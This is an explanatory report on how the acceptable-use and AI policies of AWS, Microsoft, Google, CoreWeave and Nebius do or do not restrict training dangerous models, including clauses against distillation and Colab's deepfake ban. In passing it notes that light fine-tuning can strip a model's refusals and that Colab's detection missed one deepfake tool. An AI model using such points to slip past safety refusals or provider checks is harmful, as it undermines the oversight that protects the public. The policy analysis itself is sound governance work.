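# What cloud providers' AI terms say about training dangerous models

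## How a cloud contract reaches a customer that trains AI

Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet. The largest, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Smaller firms specialise in renting out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most artificial intelligence (AI) runs. Providers publish terms that customers accept in order to use the service, and these now include rules on AI. Most of these rules restrict what customers do with AI, such as using it to deceive or harass people or to spread malware. The terms contain far less about which models customers may make, including models that could help someone kill large numbers of people.

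Cloud contracts matter because much of the AI industry rents its computing power. Training an advanced model takes a data centre with tens of thousands of specialised chips, and Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the upfront cost leads many developers to rent rather than build. Their examples are OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's partnerships with AWS and Google Cloud. Some developers own their data centres. Meta runs data centres for its own use, and Google and Microsoft are cloud providers themselves, so cloud contracts don't limit what these companies train in their own data centres.

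### Three ways to get AI from a cloud

The most basic cloud service is raw compute, which the industry calls infrastructure as a service. The provider supplies the building, power, network and chips, usually as virtual machines. The customer installs its own software, uploads its data and runs its training program. Amazon's EC2 and Google's Compute Engine work this way. The provider decides who gets machines and can switch them off, but it has a limited view of what happens on them. According to Heim and colleagues, the provider has billing records and basic technical data on how hard the hardware is working. It cannot tell what data a customer is training on without access to the customer's code and files.

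A managed machine-learning platform (platform as a service) adds the software environment in which training happens. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* describes Microsoft as responsible for the computing infrastructure, the training environment and hosting, while the customer still selects the model, fine-tunes it and builds it into a product. Amazon SageMaker and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) are platforms of this kind.

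Customers who do not want to train anything can use a hosted model. The provider runs a finished model, and the customer sends it requests and gets back answers without holding a copy. The provider controls nearly everything and can filter or record the requests and answers. AWS reserves the right to run automated detection of harmful content on Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several companies.

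These labels are not used consistently. Heim and colleagues class access to ready-made models as software as a service, but Microsoft uses that term for complete applications such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and counts its Azure AI services as a platform. Bedrock is also hard to classify, because AWS lets customers fine-tune some of the models there with their own data. The label matters less for the contract than whether the customer brings its own training program or uses an AI service that the provider has built.

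### How a model gets made, and when it becomes dangerous

An AI model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. Training includes both pretraining, which sets the parameters from scratch, and fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model. In pretraining, a language model predicts the next fragment of text, or token, across trillions of tokens, and its parameters are adjusted slightly after each batch of predictions. Fine-tuning uses example answers, people's ratings, or tasks whose results a computer can check. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change its parameters.

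The stages differ enormously in cost. Engineers measure training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb for language models is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Pretraining a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 100,000 times less.

Dangerous capabilities mostly develop during training, but they are hard to trace to one stage. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge, including knowledge of virology or software flaws, without anyone selecting those skills individually. Fine-tuning now also creates abilities that the pretrained model did not have in usable form, because developers put a great deal of computing into teaching models to carry out long tasks. Even a small fine-tuning run can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, which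 adds little ability but makes the existing ability available to anyone. A model with a web browser, laboratory software or more time to work on each answer can do things that it could not do in a plain conversation, so a capability may go unnoticed for months after training ends.

### The layers of the contract

A cloud contract consists of several documents, and which ones apply depends on what the customer rents. AWS is the clearest example.

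The AWS Customer Agreement is the base contract, and it takes effect when a customer clicks to accept it or starts using a service. The version of 1 June 2026 incorporates by reference a group of documents called the Policies, so they bind the customer as if they were printed in the agreement. The two that matter for AI are the Service Terms and the acceptable use policy (AUP). The Service Terms contain rules for particular services and an opening part that applies to all services. The AUP lists what customers may not do with any service.

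AWS also has an AI use policy, the AWS Responsible AI Policy. It applies through the Service Terms, one level below the Customer Agreement, and is not one of the Policies that the Customer Agreement itself incorporates. Under clause 1.23 of the Service Terms (version of 11 May 2026), customers are responsible for complying with the policy if they use AI and machine-learning services that AWS provides, including other companies' models. The policy's first sentence gives the same scope.

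On a natural reading, a customer who rents EC2 machines and runs its own training program is not using an AI service that AWS provides. EC2 is also absent from the list of "AI Services" in clause 50.1, though this is only supporting evidence because the list defines a term for other clauses. AWS does not explicitly exempt raw compute, and one could argue that a machine full of AI chips is effectively a machine-learning service. The narrower reading, which excludes raw compute, still seems better. SageMaker's status is less clear. Clause 50.1 includes only one part of it, an agent that helps customers customise models, but the general wording of the Responsible AI Policy seems broad enough to cover the whole platform.

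The contract still covers customers that rent only raw compute. AWS defines "Your Content" to include software, data and the computational results that a customer derives from them by using the services, which includes a newly trained model. Customers must ensure that their content and any use of it comply with the Policies and the law, so the AUP applies to a model trained on EC2. A customer also remains responsible if it lets someone else use the machines, because AWS treats whatever the customer permits or facilitates as the customer's own act.

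The last layer of terms comes from the companies that make the models. Under the Service Terms, customers who use another company's model on Bedrock agree to that model's own conditions, which AWS lists by maker in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Anthropic sells its Claude models on Bedrock itself, under commercial terms that incorporate its Usage Policy. AWS sells the Qwen models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the customer takes on a further licence for each model. A customer who sends a single question to Claude through Bedrock has therefore accepted at least six sets of rules: the Customer Agreement, the Service Terms, the AUP, the Responsible AI Policy, Anthropic's commercial terms and Anthropic's Usage Policy. A customer who pretrains a new model on EC2 has probably accepted only the first three.

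Microsoft structures its terms differently, with much the same result. Its acceptable use policy (AUP) is part of the general terms for its online services, which Microsoft applies to Azure. In June 2026, Microsoft's *For Online Services* applied the AUP to every online service and, in a separate paragraph, required customers of "Microsoft AI Services" to follow an Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct as well. Microsoft has since reworded that paragraph, and its *Summary of Changes* lists the edits as clarifications. The model makers' terms are on a separate page, where Microsoft gives xAI, the maker of the Grok models, the right to enforce xAI's acceptable use policy against Microsoft's customers.

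Google Cloud adds its Prohibited Use Policy to the AUP only for its Generative AI Services, a narrower scope than AWS's. The Compute Engine section of its terms covers reservations and capacity and does not mention AI. Elsewhere, the terms distinguish a "Customer Model", which includes any model the customer creates without using one of Google's pretrained models, from a "Modified Google Model", which the customer adapts from one of Google's. These categories determine who owns the resulting model and who bears the liability, and they do not depend on what the model can do.

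| Provider | Every service, raw compute included | Added for AI services | Added for another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Customer Agreement, Service Terms, AUP | Responsible AI Policy | The maker's terms, such as Anthropic's |
| Microsoft | Licensing agreement and online services terms, with the AUP inside them | Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct | The maker's terms, such as xAI's |
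| Google Cloud | Main agreement, Service Specific Terms, AUP | Prohibited Use Policy, for generative AI only | The separate terms that come with the model |

These documents are the default terms, and the largest AI developers may sign something different. The AWS Service Terms work with either the Customer Agreement or any "other agreement" a customer has with AWS, and big customers commonly negotiate one. These negotiated contracts are rarely public, so one could add conditions on training or soften the published rules without outsiders knowing.

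The documents also differ in rank and in how soon changes to them take effect. Where AWS's documents conflict, the Service Terms override the Customer Agreement, which overrides the Acceptable Use Policy. AWS can generally change any of them immediately by posting a new version. Microsoft keeps a subscription's terms fixed until the subscription renews. For pay-as-you-go customers, that is one billing period, but Microsoft also sells reservations of up to three years. A new rule on training could therefore apparently bind most AWS customers the day it was published, but take years to reach some Azure customers.

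### Restricting use and restricting training

A use restriction forbids a purpose, an application or a kind of output. An invented example:

> Customer will not use the Services to develop or produce a biological weapon.

A training restriction forbids or conditions the making of a model, whatever anyone later does with it. An invented example:

> Customer will not use the Services to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP unless it has first agreed a plan with Provider for testing the model for dangerous biological capabilities.

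The two clauses can be confused because both begin with the customer's use of the services, and training a model on rented machines is itself such a use. To prove a breach of the first clause, a provider needs evidence about a weapon, or at least about the customer's purpose. For the second, it needs to show only how large the training run was and that there was no agreed plan, whatever the customer intended.

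Suppose three customers each train a model that is unusually capable in virology. The first plans to sell it to a terrorist group. The second is a drug company with legitimate aims that leaves its model on a poorly secured server. The third is building a general assistant and doesn't know that the model has learned virology. The use restriction can be enforced against the first customer if someone discovers the plan. It does not cover the other two, although their models could also end up with a terrorist group. The training restriction applies only to customers whose training runs are large enough, whatever their intentions.

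A customer can train a model on one provider's machines, copy out the parameters, and run the model on another provider's machines or its own. The first provider has then supplied everything needed to create the capability, but it can't detect or stop any use of it because the model runs elsewhere.

A training restriction need not concern safety. For example, a clause that forbids customers to train a rival to the provider's own model is a training restriction because it governs how a model is made, not how it is used later.

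### What counts as a dangerous model

In this report, a dangerous model is one whose capabilities or behaviour could contribute to mass casualties or comparable harm, either because people misuse it or because its operators lose control of it. Even people who agree that such models are possible disagree about which ones qualify.

The word "contribute" is part of the problem, because a model that explains textbook microbiology contributes something to a would-be poisoner, just as a library does. One common answer is to count only the help a model gives beyond what a person could get without it. This is sensible, but it makes the verdict depend on the person, because the same model may greatly increase what a novice can do while adding nothing for a trained virologist.

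People also disagree about whether danger is a property of the model at all. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and much depends on who gets access first and with what safeguards. People who think access matters most will see rules on use as roughly the right tool. Others reply that access does not stay fixed. Thieves can copy parameters, and a little fine-tuning can remove refusals, so the model's capabilities determine how much harm is eventually possible. This reply seems hard to answer for models that anyone can download, but it is weaker for a hosted model behind good security.

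The disagreement over loss of control is different because it concerns how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. Some researchers consider this the main danger from advanced AI, while others consider it remote. A tester might question a model to assess its knowledge of chemistry, but cannot settle this disagreement the same way.

The most awkward problem for a contract that restricts training is timing. The restriction has to apply before or during training, when there is no finished model to examine, so it needs a proxy for danger that can be measured in advance. The usual proxy is the amount of computing, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and colleagues defend it by arguing that the most advanced systems, which have the potential for dangerous capabilities, need a great deal of computing, and that a high threshold leaves nearly all other customers unaffected.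 But a modest model trained on specialised biological data could be more dangerous than a far larger one trained to recommend films, and a FLOP threshold would catch the film model instead.

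## What AWS, Microsoft and Google forbid

AWS, Microsoft and Google each have an acceptable use policy (AUP) and an AI use policy. CoreWeave and Nebius, smaller companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, each have one AUP that covers their whole service. None of these eight policies forbids customers to train a dangerous model, limits the size of a training run, or mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Several have a general clause about harm or risk, but it is debatable whether a training run could breach it.

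### Rules that cover rented GPUs

Customers on raw compute answer mainly to the AUP, so these are the rules that count for the largest training runs.

AWS last changed its acceptable use policy (AUP) on 1 July 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT (AWS 2021). Its six prohibitions bar customers from using AWS for illegal or fraudulent activity, to violate other people's rights, to threaten or encourage violence, terrorism or "other serious harm", to promote child sexual exploitation, to attack the security of any computer system or network, or to send spam. The policy does not mention weapons or AI. It has no separate entry for malware, although spreading malware would breach the security clause.

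Microsoft's AUP is newer and longer, with twelve entries in August 2026. Much like AWS's, it forbids customers to break the law, violate others' rights, break into systems or distribute malware. Five other entries protect Microsoft's own services, for instance by forbidding customers to scrape data out of them or get around limits on automated requests. Four of those five date from May and June 2026, according to the July edition of *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), in which the licensing consultancy SAMexpert compares the old and new wording. Microsoft described its June edits as clarifications, but SAMexpert counts three bans that had not applied to every service before. One of them protects AI models in Microsoft's services from theft by forbidding customers to extract the models' weights (their parameters).

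Microsoft bars uses in which a failure of the service could lead to death, serious injury or severe damage, unless the customer follows a separate section on high-risk use. That section is about reliability, so a hospital that runs patient monitors on Azure must make sure that patients stay safe if Azure goes down. The term has little bearing on training dangerous models, because a crashed training run hurts nobody, even if the finished model would have been dangerous. AWS has a comparable term for its AI services, which it does not intend for hazardous environments or critical systems.

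Google's AUP is undated. In October 2026, the part that applies to every service had nine prohibitions. The policy bans illegal activity, including terrorism and violence that can cause death or serious harm, and the distribution of viruses and other destructive or deceptive items. Google has updated it to expressly cover AI agents. The policy mentions weapons only once, in the extra rules for Google Maps Platform, which forbid customers from assisting in the use of weapons if that use would probably break the law. The weapons clause therefore applies to a company that builds a targeting map with Google's geographic data, but not to one that trains a model on thousands of Google's chips.

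CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy*, last updated on 17 September 2021, is almost as old as AWS's but goes further. It bans content that creates a risk to "public safety or health", or to the safety or health of any individual, and technology, including software, that may damage or interfere with computer systems. Customers also need written consent before they "conduct any security or malware research on or using" CoreWeave's services. Of the rules in the eight policies, this comes closest to a condition on training a dangerous model, because it applies to the research itself, regardless of how the customer uses the results. A company that wanted to use CoreWeave's GPUs to train a model to find exploitable software flaws would arguably need consent first. CoreWeave has no equivalent rule for biology.

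The opening clause of Nebius' *Acceptable Use Policy*, published on 31 March 2025, is similarly broad and lets Nebius act against a customer for any activity that is illegal or "may be harmful" to third parties. The policy is also stricter about malware than the hyperscalers' AUPs because it bans creating or enabling material that facilitates malicious code, as well as distributing it. Neither CoreWeave's AUP nor Nebius' mentions AI or weapons.

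### Rules for AI services only

AWS's Responsible AI Policy, last updated on 13 January 2025, forbids customers to use its AI services for intentional disinformation, to invade people's privacy, to depict people without their consent, to abuse minors, to harass or harm individuals or specific groups, to get around safety filters on purpose, or to carry out a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control. The last prohibition covers autonomous weapons, such as a drone that chose and killed its own targets. It would not cover a model that helped a person design a nerve agent, because a human would still decide whether to use the weapon.

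Customers who use the services for decisions about matters such as hiring or medical care must also assess the risks and arrange human oversight. Customers agree to tell AWS on request what they intend to use the services for, so AWS could ask before a training run began.

The Responsible AI Policy applies to what AWS calls "AI/ML Services", which probably excludes rented EC2 machines, as explained earlier. It does cover some training, because the list of AI services in the AWS Service Terms includes Amazon Nova Forge, which lets customers build their own models from partly trained versions of Amazon's Nova models. Customers who train a model there must follow all seven prohibitions, but none of them restricts what the new model may be able to do. Even if AWS extended the policy to every rented GPU, it would still have no rule against training a dangerous model.

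Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct is the most detailed of the AI use policies. Version 2.0, dated 1 April 2025, lists 21 usage restrictions and many kinds of prohibited content, but the detail is uneven. At least four restrictions deal with facial recognition, including one specifically on police officers' mobile cameras, and another bans erotic and romantic chatbots. The Code covers terrorism mainly as a type of content, such as material that praises terrorists or offers them aid. The malware entry covers content that supports malware campaigns or unlawful attacks already under way. Nothing in the Code deals with weapons.

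The Code applies to "Microsoft AI Services", a term that Microsoft defines in the glossary to its Product Terms. Until June 2026, according to the June edition of SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), the Code covered only Microsoft's own AI services and the models Microsoft sold directly. It now covers every model that a customer deploys through Microsoft Foundry, Azure's platform for building AI applications. Under the new wording, other companies' models in Foundry "will be deemed Microsoft AI Services" for the purposes of the Code.

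That wording suggests the term doesn't cover everything on Azure that involves AI, since Microsoft would otherwise hardly have needed a special sentence to add those models. A plain virtual machine with GPUs is therefore most likely outside the Code, though this is an inference from how Microsoft uses the term. It is less clear whether the Code covers Azure Machine Learning, the platform on which customers train their own models. In June 2026, Microsoft introduced the category "Microsoft Azure AI Services" to apply some common terms to all Azure services incorporating AI, and a machine-learning platform seems to fit that description. But Azure Machine Learning has its own section in the terms, where Microsoft classes other companies' models as "Non-Microsoft Products" without repeating the sentence that brings Foundry's models under the Code.

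The boundary produces odd results. If a customer fine-tunes an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) through Foundry, the Code applies, but it probably does not apply if the customer fine-tunes the same model on the same data on a rented GPU machine.

Microsoft also requires customers to follow the latest version of the Code. Most of Microsoft's other terms stay fixed until a subscription renews, so a new rule on training would take effect much sooner in the Code than in the AUP. But a rule in the Code would not apply to customers who rent only machines, including most of those who might pretrain a very large model.

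Microsoft checks customers before giving them access to a few services, which it calls Limited Access Services. Customers must register, state their purposes and keep to them. The list in the Microsoft Azure terms includes face recognition, custom voices, models with modified content filters, and Microsoft Discovery, a platform for scientific research. Microsoft added Discovery in June 2026 without announcing it, and SAMexpert notes that Microsoft gives no reason in the terms for restricting it. Rented GPUs are not on the list, but the arrangement shows that a hyperscaler can make access depend on a declared purpose.

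Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, covers "interactions with generative AI" in the Google products that refer to it. Google Cloud applies it to its Generative AI Services, so a customer who rents GPUs to pretrain a model is bound only by the AUP. Most of the bans concern generating or distributing content, including content that facilitates terrorism, violence, self-harm or malware. The word "facilitates" makes the malware ban broader than the one in Microsoft's Code, which applies only if the content supports an unlawful attack or campaign. Google's policy bans content that would make one easier.

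The same policy comes closest of the eight texts to addressing chemical weapons. Its examples of facilitating illegal activity include instructions for synthesising or obtaining illegal or regulated substances, which would arguably cover a recipe for a nerve agent and perhaps one for a tightly controlled virus. But Google may make exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, and much legitimate biology would qualify.

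### Mass-casualty weapons

These policies forbid less than is commonly thought. They are often described as banning the worst uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, and leaving out only training.

| Policy and date | Covers rented GPUs? | Abuse | Malware | Weapons | Biological or chemical weapons by name | Training of dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AUP, July 2021 | Yes | Child exploitation, encouraging violence, violating rights | Not by name; attacks on any system's security | No | No | No |
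| AWS Responsible AI Policy, January 2025 | Probably not | Harassment, harm to minors, impersonation, sexual imagery without consent | No; left to the AUP | Lethal functions without human control | No | No |
| Microsoft AUP, June 2026 | Yes | Only as a violation of others' rights | Distributing it | No | No | No |
| Microsoft Code of Conduct, April 2025 | Probably not | Long list, from grooming to hate speech | Content supporting attacks or campaigns | No | No | No |
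| Google Cloud AUP, undated | Yes | Child abuse, explicit imagery without consent | Distributing it | Google Maps Platform only | No | No |
| Google Prohibited Use Policy, December 2024 | No | Long list, from bullying to self-harm | Content that facilitates it | No | No; "illegal or regulated substances" | No |
| CoreWeave AUP, September 2021 | Yes | Harassment, threats, child pornography | Any technology that may damage systems; research needs consent | No | No | No, apart from security research |
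| Nebius AUP, March 2025 | Yes | Illegal pornography, abusive content | Creating, distributing or enabling it | No | No | No |

The omission makes little difference when a customer is actually building a weapon, because making biological or chemical weapons is a crime in most countries and all five providers ban illegal use. It matters more at earlier stages, when the work is legal or nobody can yet show what it is for. A clause that named these weapons could cover lawful but risky work that a ban on illegal use does not, such as compiling a dataset on how to make a pathogen more transmissible.

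By contrast, Anthropic's Usage Policy, which customers accept when they use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, explicitly forbids work on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A customer who uses Claude on Bedrock therefore has a specific ban on bioweapons from Anthropic but only general language from AWS.

### Whether a broad clause could cover training

The best candidate for a ban on training dangerous models is the second restriction in Microsoft's Code, which forbids customers to use its AI services "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". The word "can" means that possible harm is enough, so the customer's intentions do not seem to matter and nobody needs to have been harmed. The word "society" fits a catastrophe better than almost any other wording in these texts. Fine-tuning a model in Foundry is certainly a use of the service.

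The Code's exceptions also suggest that it restricts training on prohibited content. Microsoft allows customers to handle such content to train or fine-tune safety systems, and to fine-tune models that stop people from generating it. This exception would be unnecessary unless training on the content for other reasons broke the Code. Elsewhere, Microsoft bars scenarios in which a customer cannot apply the system in a way that mitigates "potential negative consequences to people and society". Someone who fine-tuned a model on pathogen data and then published the parameters might struggle to show how they had mitigated those consequences.

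The case against applying the clause to training starts from the fact that a literal reading would put every customer in breach. Even a chatbot that drafts letters can inflict harm by getting a legal deadline wrong. The clause therefore has to be narrowed, and the natural way to do that is to look at what the customer does with the service. When a customer trains a model, the harm usually comes later and from another person, who may be running a copy of the model on another company's machines. On closer reading, the exceptions also support this narrower interpretation, because they concern harmful content that goes into or comes out of a system. A collection of published virology papers is not prohibited content, even if a model trained on all of them is dangerous. Courts in many countries also read an unclear standard term against the company that drafted it.

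The clause probably covers a customer who fine-tunes a model for a harmful purpose, and it may cover one whose training data is itself close to instructions for causing mass harm. It does not seem to cover training a generally capable model with legitimate uses. Even on the widest reading, the clause applies only to Microsoft's AI services, so it most likely does not cover a customer who pretrains a model on rented machines.

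The clause on serious harm in the AWS AUP applies to rented machines, but it does not obviously cover training a model. It forbids customers to threaten, incite, promote or actively encourage serious harm, all of which people do by communicating. AWS also forbids customers to "facilitate" other people's prohibited use of AWS, but a customer who publishes a dangerous model for strangers to run at home is not helping them to use AWS. In the Responsible AI Policy, AWS forbids using its AI services to harm individuals or groups. Because this wording lacks Microsoft's "can", it seems to require harm, or at least an attempt at it.

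Google Cloud's AUP forbids customers to distribute destructive items, which could perhaps include a file of dangerous parameters. But the clause's other examples are viruses, worms, corrupted files and hoaxes, so the rule seems to be about files that damage or deceive whoever receives them. The clause also covers only distribution, so a customer could train the model and keep it without breaching it.

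On wording alone, the GPU specialists have a stronger basis than the hyperscalers for objecting to a training run. CoreWeave's clause on risks to public safety or health applies whatever the customer intended, and a trained model stored on CoreWeave's machines is content in the ordinary sense. But CoreWeave put the clause under the heading of violent, harassing or abusive content, next to threats and the promotion of terrorism, and in 2021 it presumably had websites and messages in mind. Nebius's ban on activities that may be harmful to others has no such context to narrow it, but it has the same problem as Microsoft's clause, since most businesses do something that may harm somebody.

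CoreWeave's clause is the more convincing of the two because it names a particular kind of danger. If CoreWeave learned that a customer's model could walk an amateur through making a pandemic virus, it could reasonably conclude that the model created a risk to public health. That would give CoreWeave grounds to act after the discovery, but the customer would have had little way of knowing before training that the policy required anything of it.

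The bans on illegal activity work differently because the law determines what they cover. Microsoft forbids using its services in any way that a law, regulation, or governmental order or decree prohibits, and the other providers have similar clauses. If a legislature restricted the training of certain models, a customer in that jurisdiction who broke the law would also breach its cloud contract, even if the provider hadn't changed its terms. These clauses add no restrictions where the law allows the training, so they cover a customer who trains a model as one step in preparing an attack, but not one who trains the same model for a lawful purpose.

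### Three invented customers

Suppose three companies each start a training project. Customer A pretrains a very large general-purpose model on rented GPUs. Customer B downloads an open-weight model to rented GPUs and fine-tunes it on data about which mutations help viruses spread between people. Customer C fine-tunes a proprietary model, hosted by its cloud provider, on the same data. All three have honest aims and obtained their data lawfully. Nobody has used any of the finished models yet.

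**Customer A** breaks no clause on AWS or Google Cloud, even if its model is the most dangerous of the three. On Azure, its one worry is Microsoft's ban on replicating "product functionality", which concerns competition and would apply equally to a harmless model. CoreWeave is the provider most likely to require approval beforehand, because A may need written consent under its rule on security research if the training includes practice in breaking into software. On Nebius, someone could argue that A has broken the rules by creating a model able to write malware, since such a model is material that facilitates malware. A would reply that the same is true of an ordinary programming tool. That reply seems right for a general model, but weaker for one that A had trained specifically to attack computers.

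**Customer B** is in nearly the same position on the three hyperscalers, even though its data is sensitive. It uses raw compute, so the AI use policies probably do not apply, but the general AUPs do, and they don't mention biology. If B breached the terms, it would probably be for reasons other than the model's danger. For example, B might be violating patients' rights if the dataset contained their genetic records without their consent. The open-weight model's licence could also matter, because AWS makes customers responsible for complying with the licence terms of any software they run. Some open-weight licences forbid work on weapons, while others, such as the widely used Apache 2.0 licence, don't restrict how the model is used.

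CoreWeave could make a better case against B than against A. B has chosen data about how viruses spread, so it can foresee the risk to public health, which A perhaps cannot. But a model that predicts dangerous mutations also helps people design vaccines, and the clause gives no method for weighing that benefit against the risk. If B wanted the model to build a weapon, training it would already breach every provider's ban on illegal activity, but someone would have to discover B's purpose.

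**Customer C** has the most rules to follow, but on AWS, fine-tuning on virus data still breaks none of the seven prohibitions. The closest is the ban on intentionally circumventing safety filters and functionality. If C fine-tuned the model to stop it from refusing dangerous requests, the fine-tuning itself would arguably breach this ban. If the refusals weakened as a side effect, which can happen, C would not be in breach because the circumvention would not be intentional.

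Google's similar rule is worded more loosely. Google gives "manipulating the model to contravene our policies" as an example of circumventing safety filters, which could describe fine-tuning a model to break those policies. C's honest research would not fit that description, and the exception for scientific work would help if there were any doubt.

On Microsoft's platform, C has the weakest defence of the three customers, because both the Code and its clause on harm apply. A model that has learned which mutations spread best can plainly inflict harm on society. C would answer that the way it uses the service is ordinary research, and that should be enough for a vaccine company with good security. That answer would be less persuasive if C planned to give the model to anyone who asked. C would also need Microsoft's approval to run the model with modified content filters, so Microsoft might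 learn of the project from C's application.

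## Clauses that already restrict training

Cloud terms already contain a handful of rules that restrict training. Customer A would have broken one if it had sent several million questions to Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock and trained its new model on the answers, even if the finished model could only draft emails. Companies wrote most of these rules to protect their business, and a few to protect people from having their face or voice copied. None seems intended to prevent mass casualties, but they are still evidence of which limits on training a provider is willing to set and how it tries to notice a breach.

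### Training on another model's answers

In terms that AWS publishes, Anthropic forbids Bedrock customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Customers also may not help anyone else do this.

The clause is mainly a defence against distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The developer collects a large number of prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It then fine-tunes the student on them, adjusting the student's parameters to reduce this quantity:

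loss = −Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens of the answer)

The sum runs over the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to each one. The loss falls as the student gets better at predicting the teacher's answers. Fine-tuning on human-written examples uses the same formula, but experts are slow and expensive, while a hosted model can produce a million answers in days.

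Training on the answers also takes little compute. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each make a billion tokens, and training a 100-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the pretraining run in the earlier example. The student still needs its own pretraining, but its developer can skip much of the expensive work that made the teacher good.

All three hyperscalers' terms include clauses that restrict training. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft updates Services Agreement to prevent reverse engineering and data scraping* quotes one from Microsoft's consumer terms, which forbids using its AI services, or data from them, to create, train or improve any other AI service. Microsoft's Code of Conduct for business customers has no such clause, although its Acceptable Use Policy contains a ban on replicating "product functionality" that has a similar aim. Foundry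 customers also accept conditions from individual model makers, which vary considerably.

| Model or service | What customers may not do | What stays open to them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | Train competing models | Training models that do not compete |
| AWS's AI services | Generate content "for the express purpose of training an AI model", or develop a substantially similar model | Whatever the particular service permits |
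| Google Cloud's AI services | Use output to create or improve models similar to Google's | Distilling into a modified Google model, where a service offers this |
| Black Forest Labs' models on Foundry | Compete with the company, including by using output to "train, distill or fine tune any other AI models" | Modifying the models where the service allows it |
| Mistral's models on Foundry | Attempt to extract or steal the model | Using the output, with no express ban on training |
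| Meta's Llama models on Foundry | Use them without Meta's permission if the customer has more than 700 million monthly users | Distilling, if the product displays "Built with Llama" |

Read literally, AWS's rule for its own AI services is the broadest, because it covers training any AI model, whether or not it competes with anything. A customer who used Bedrock to label 10,000 emails as spam or not spam, then trained a small filter on the labels, would seem to be in breach unless the service permitted it. The words "express purpose" narrow the rule a little. A company that generated answers for its staff and only later decided to train on them could argue that it had no such purpose at the time.

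Google has narrowed its wording since March 2023, when its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred people from using the services it covered to develop "machine learning models or related technology" of any sort. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, from May 2023, ruled out only models that compete with Google Cloud Platform. Under the current Google Cloud terms, the restriction depends on whether the new model is similar to one of Google's. An exception for distillation lets a customer distil into a modified Google model and have sole use of the result, but Google owns the intellectual property in it. The only clause in these terms titled "Training Restriction" applies to Google, which promises not to train on customers' data without their permission.

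These clauses apply to a hosted model and its outputs, so they don't stop anyone from training a rival on rented machines with their own data. On its Agent Platform, Google Cloud explicitly exempts customers who use none of Google's pretrained models from the ban on building competing products. Anthropic rents computing power from Google Cloud and competes directly with Google's Gemini models.

Breaches are hard to spot because the company that runs the teacher model can see the prompts and answers, but the student model usually trains somewhere else. AWS's automated detection on Bedrock can look for content that might break a model maker's terms, and AWS may give the maker information about a customer's usage, but not the content itself. Anthropic could therefore learn that one customer had sent ten million requests in a weekend, but a publisher summarising its back catalogue might do the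 same. Anthropic can require customers to confirm who they are and how they use Claude, and can suspend them if it reasonably believes they are training a competitor, while Google needs only to suspect it. Suing would often be less useful because Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and generally cap damages at what the customer paid in the previous year, which for a distiller might be a small fraction of what the copied abilities are worth.

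A contract is also a weak defence against a determined developer, because it binds only the customers who accept it. A company that buys a dataset of Claude's answers from someone else may never have agreed to the terms.

A clause like this might slightly limit the spread of dangerous models, since distillation can pass a strong model's knowledge of software flaws, for instance, to a student model whose developer has no interest in teaching it to refuse. But that protection is accidental, because the clause restricts even a harmless email-writing rival and doesn't cover a dangerous model trained on its developer's own data. Anthropic can also approve an exception for a business partner, and a developer that distils its own model needs nobody's approval.

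### Deepfakes on Google Colab

Google Colab lets people run code on Google's machines from a browser, and even its free version includes some GPU time. In May 2022, Google added "creating deepfakes" to the activities it forbids on Colab.

A deepfake here is a video in which one person's face replaces another's. To make one with a program such as DeepFaceLab, the user must first train a model on many images of both people. The model learns to reduce either face to a common description of pose and expression, and to rebuild a particular person's face from that description. To swap the faces, the user feeds in frames of one person and has the model rebuild them as the other. The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in Colab* explains that models for high-resolution video quickly outgrow the memory of an ordinary graphics card, which is why hobbyists turned to cloud GPUs. The ban is worded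 in terms of deepfakes, but in practice it stopped people from training the models used to make them.

After the change, people who ran DeepFaceLab in Colab reported a warning that Google could restrict their use if they executed the code. FaceSwap, a less popular deepfake program, triggered no warning at first, so Google seems to have initially looked for a particular program rather than deepfake training in general. Google declines to explain its detection methods because people try to exploit its free computing time.

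Google's motive is less clear. Matt Tora, one of FaceSwap's developers, doubted that Google was acting for ethical reasons. He thought it wanted to keep Colab for AI researchers, its intended audience, rather than let long deepfake runs use up the GPUs. Tora was sad to lose the service for his users but called the decision "understandable".

Google's later rules point somewhat the other way. The April 2024 version of Google Colab's *Frequently Asked Questions* separates what nobody may do on Colab's machines from what only paying users may do. Paying users may run "chess training" and remote desktops, but even they may not create deepfakes, crack passwords or launch denial-of-service attacks. If Google had cared only about scarce GPUs, it should have treated deepfakes like chess, since a paying customer covers the cost of either. But the stricter list also includes file-sharing and cryptocurrency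 mining, which are at least partly about resources, so Google probably had both reasons.

The ban on chess training is about as pure a training restriction as any in these terms, though chess models are perhaps among the least dangerous.

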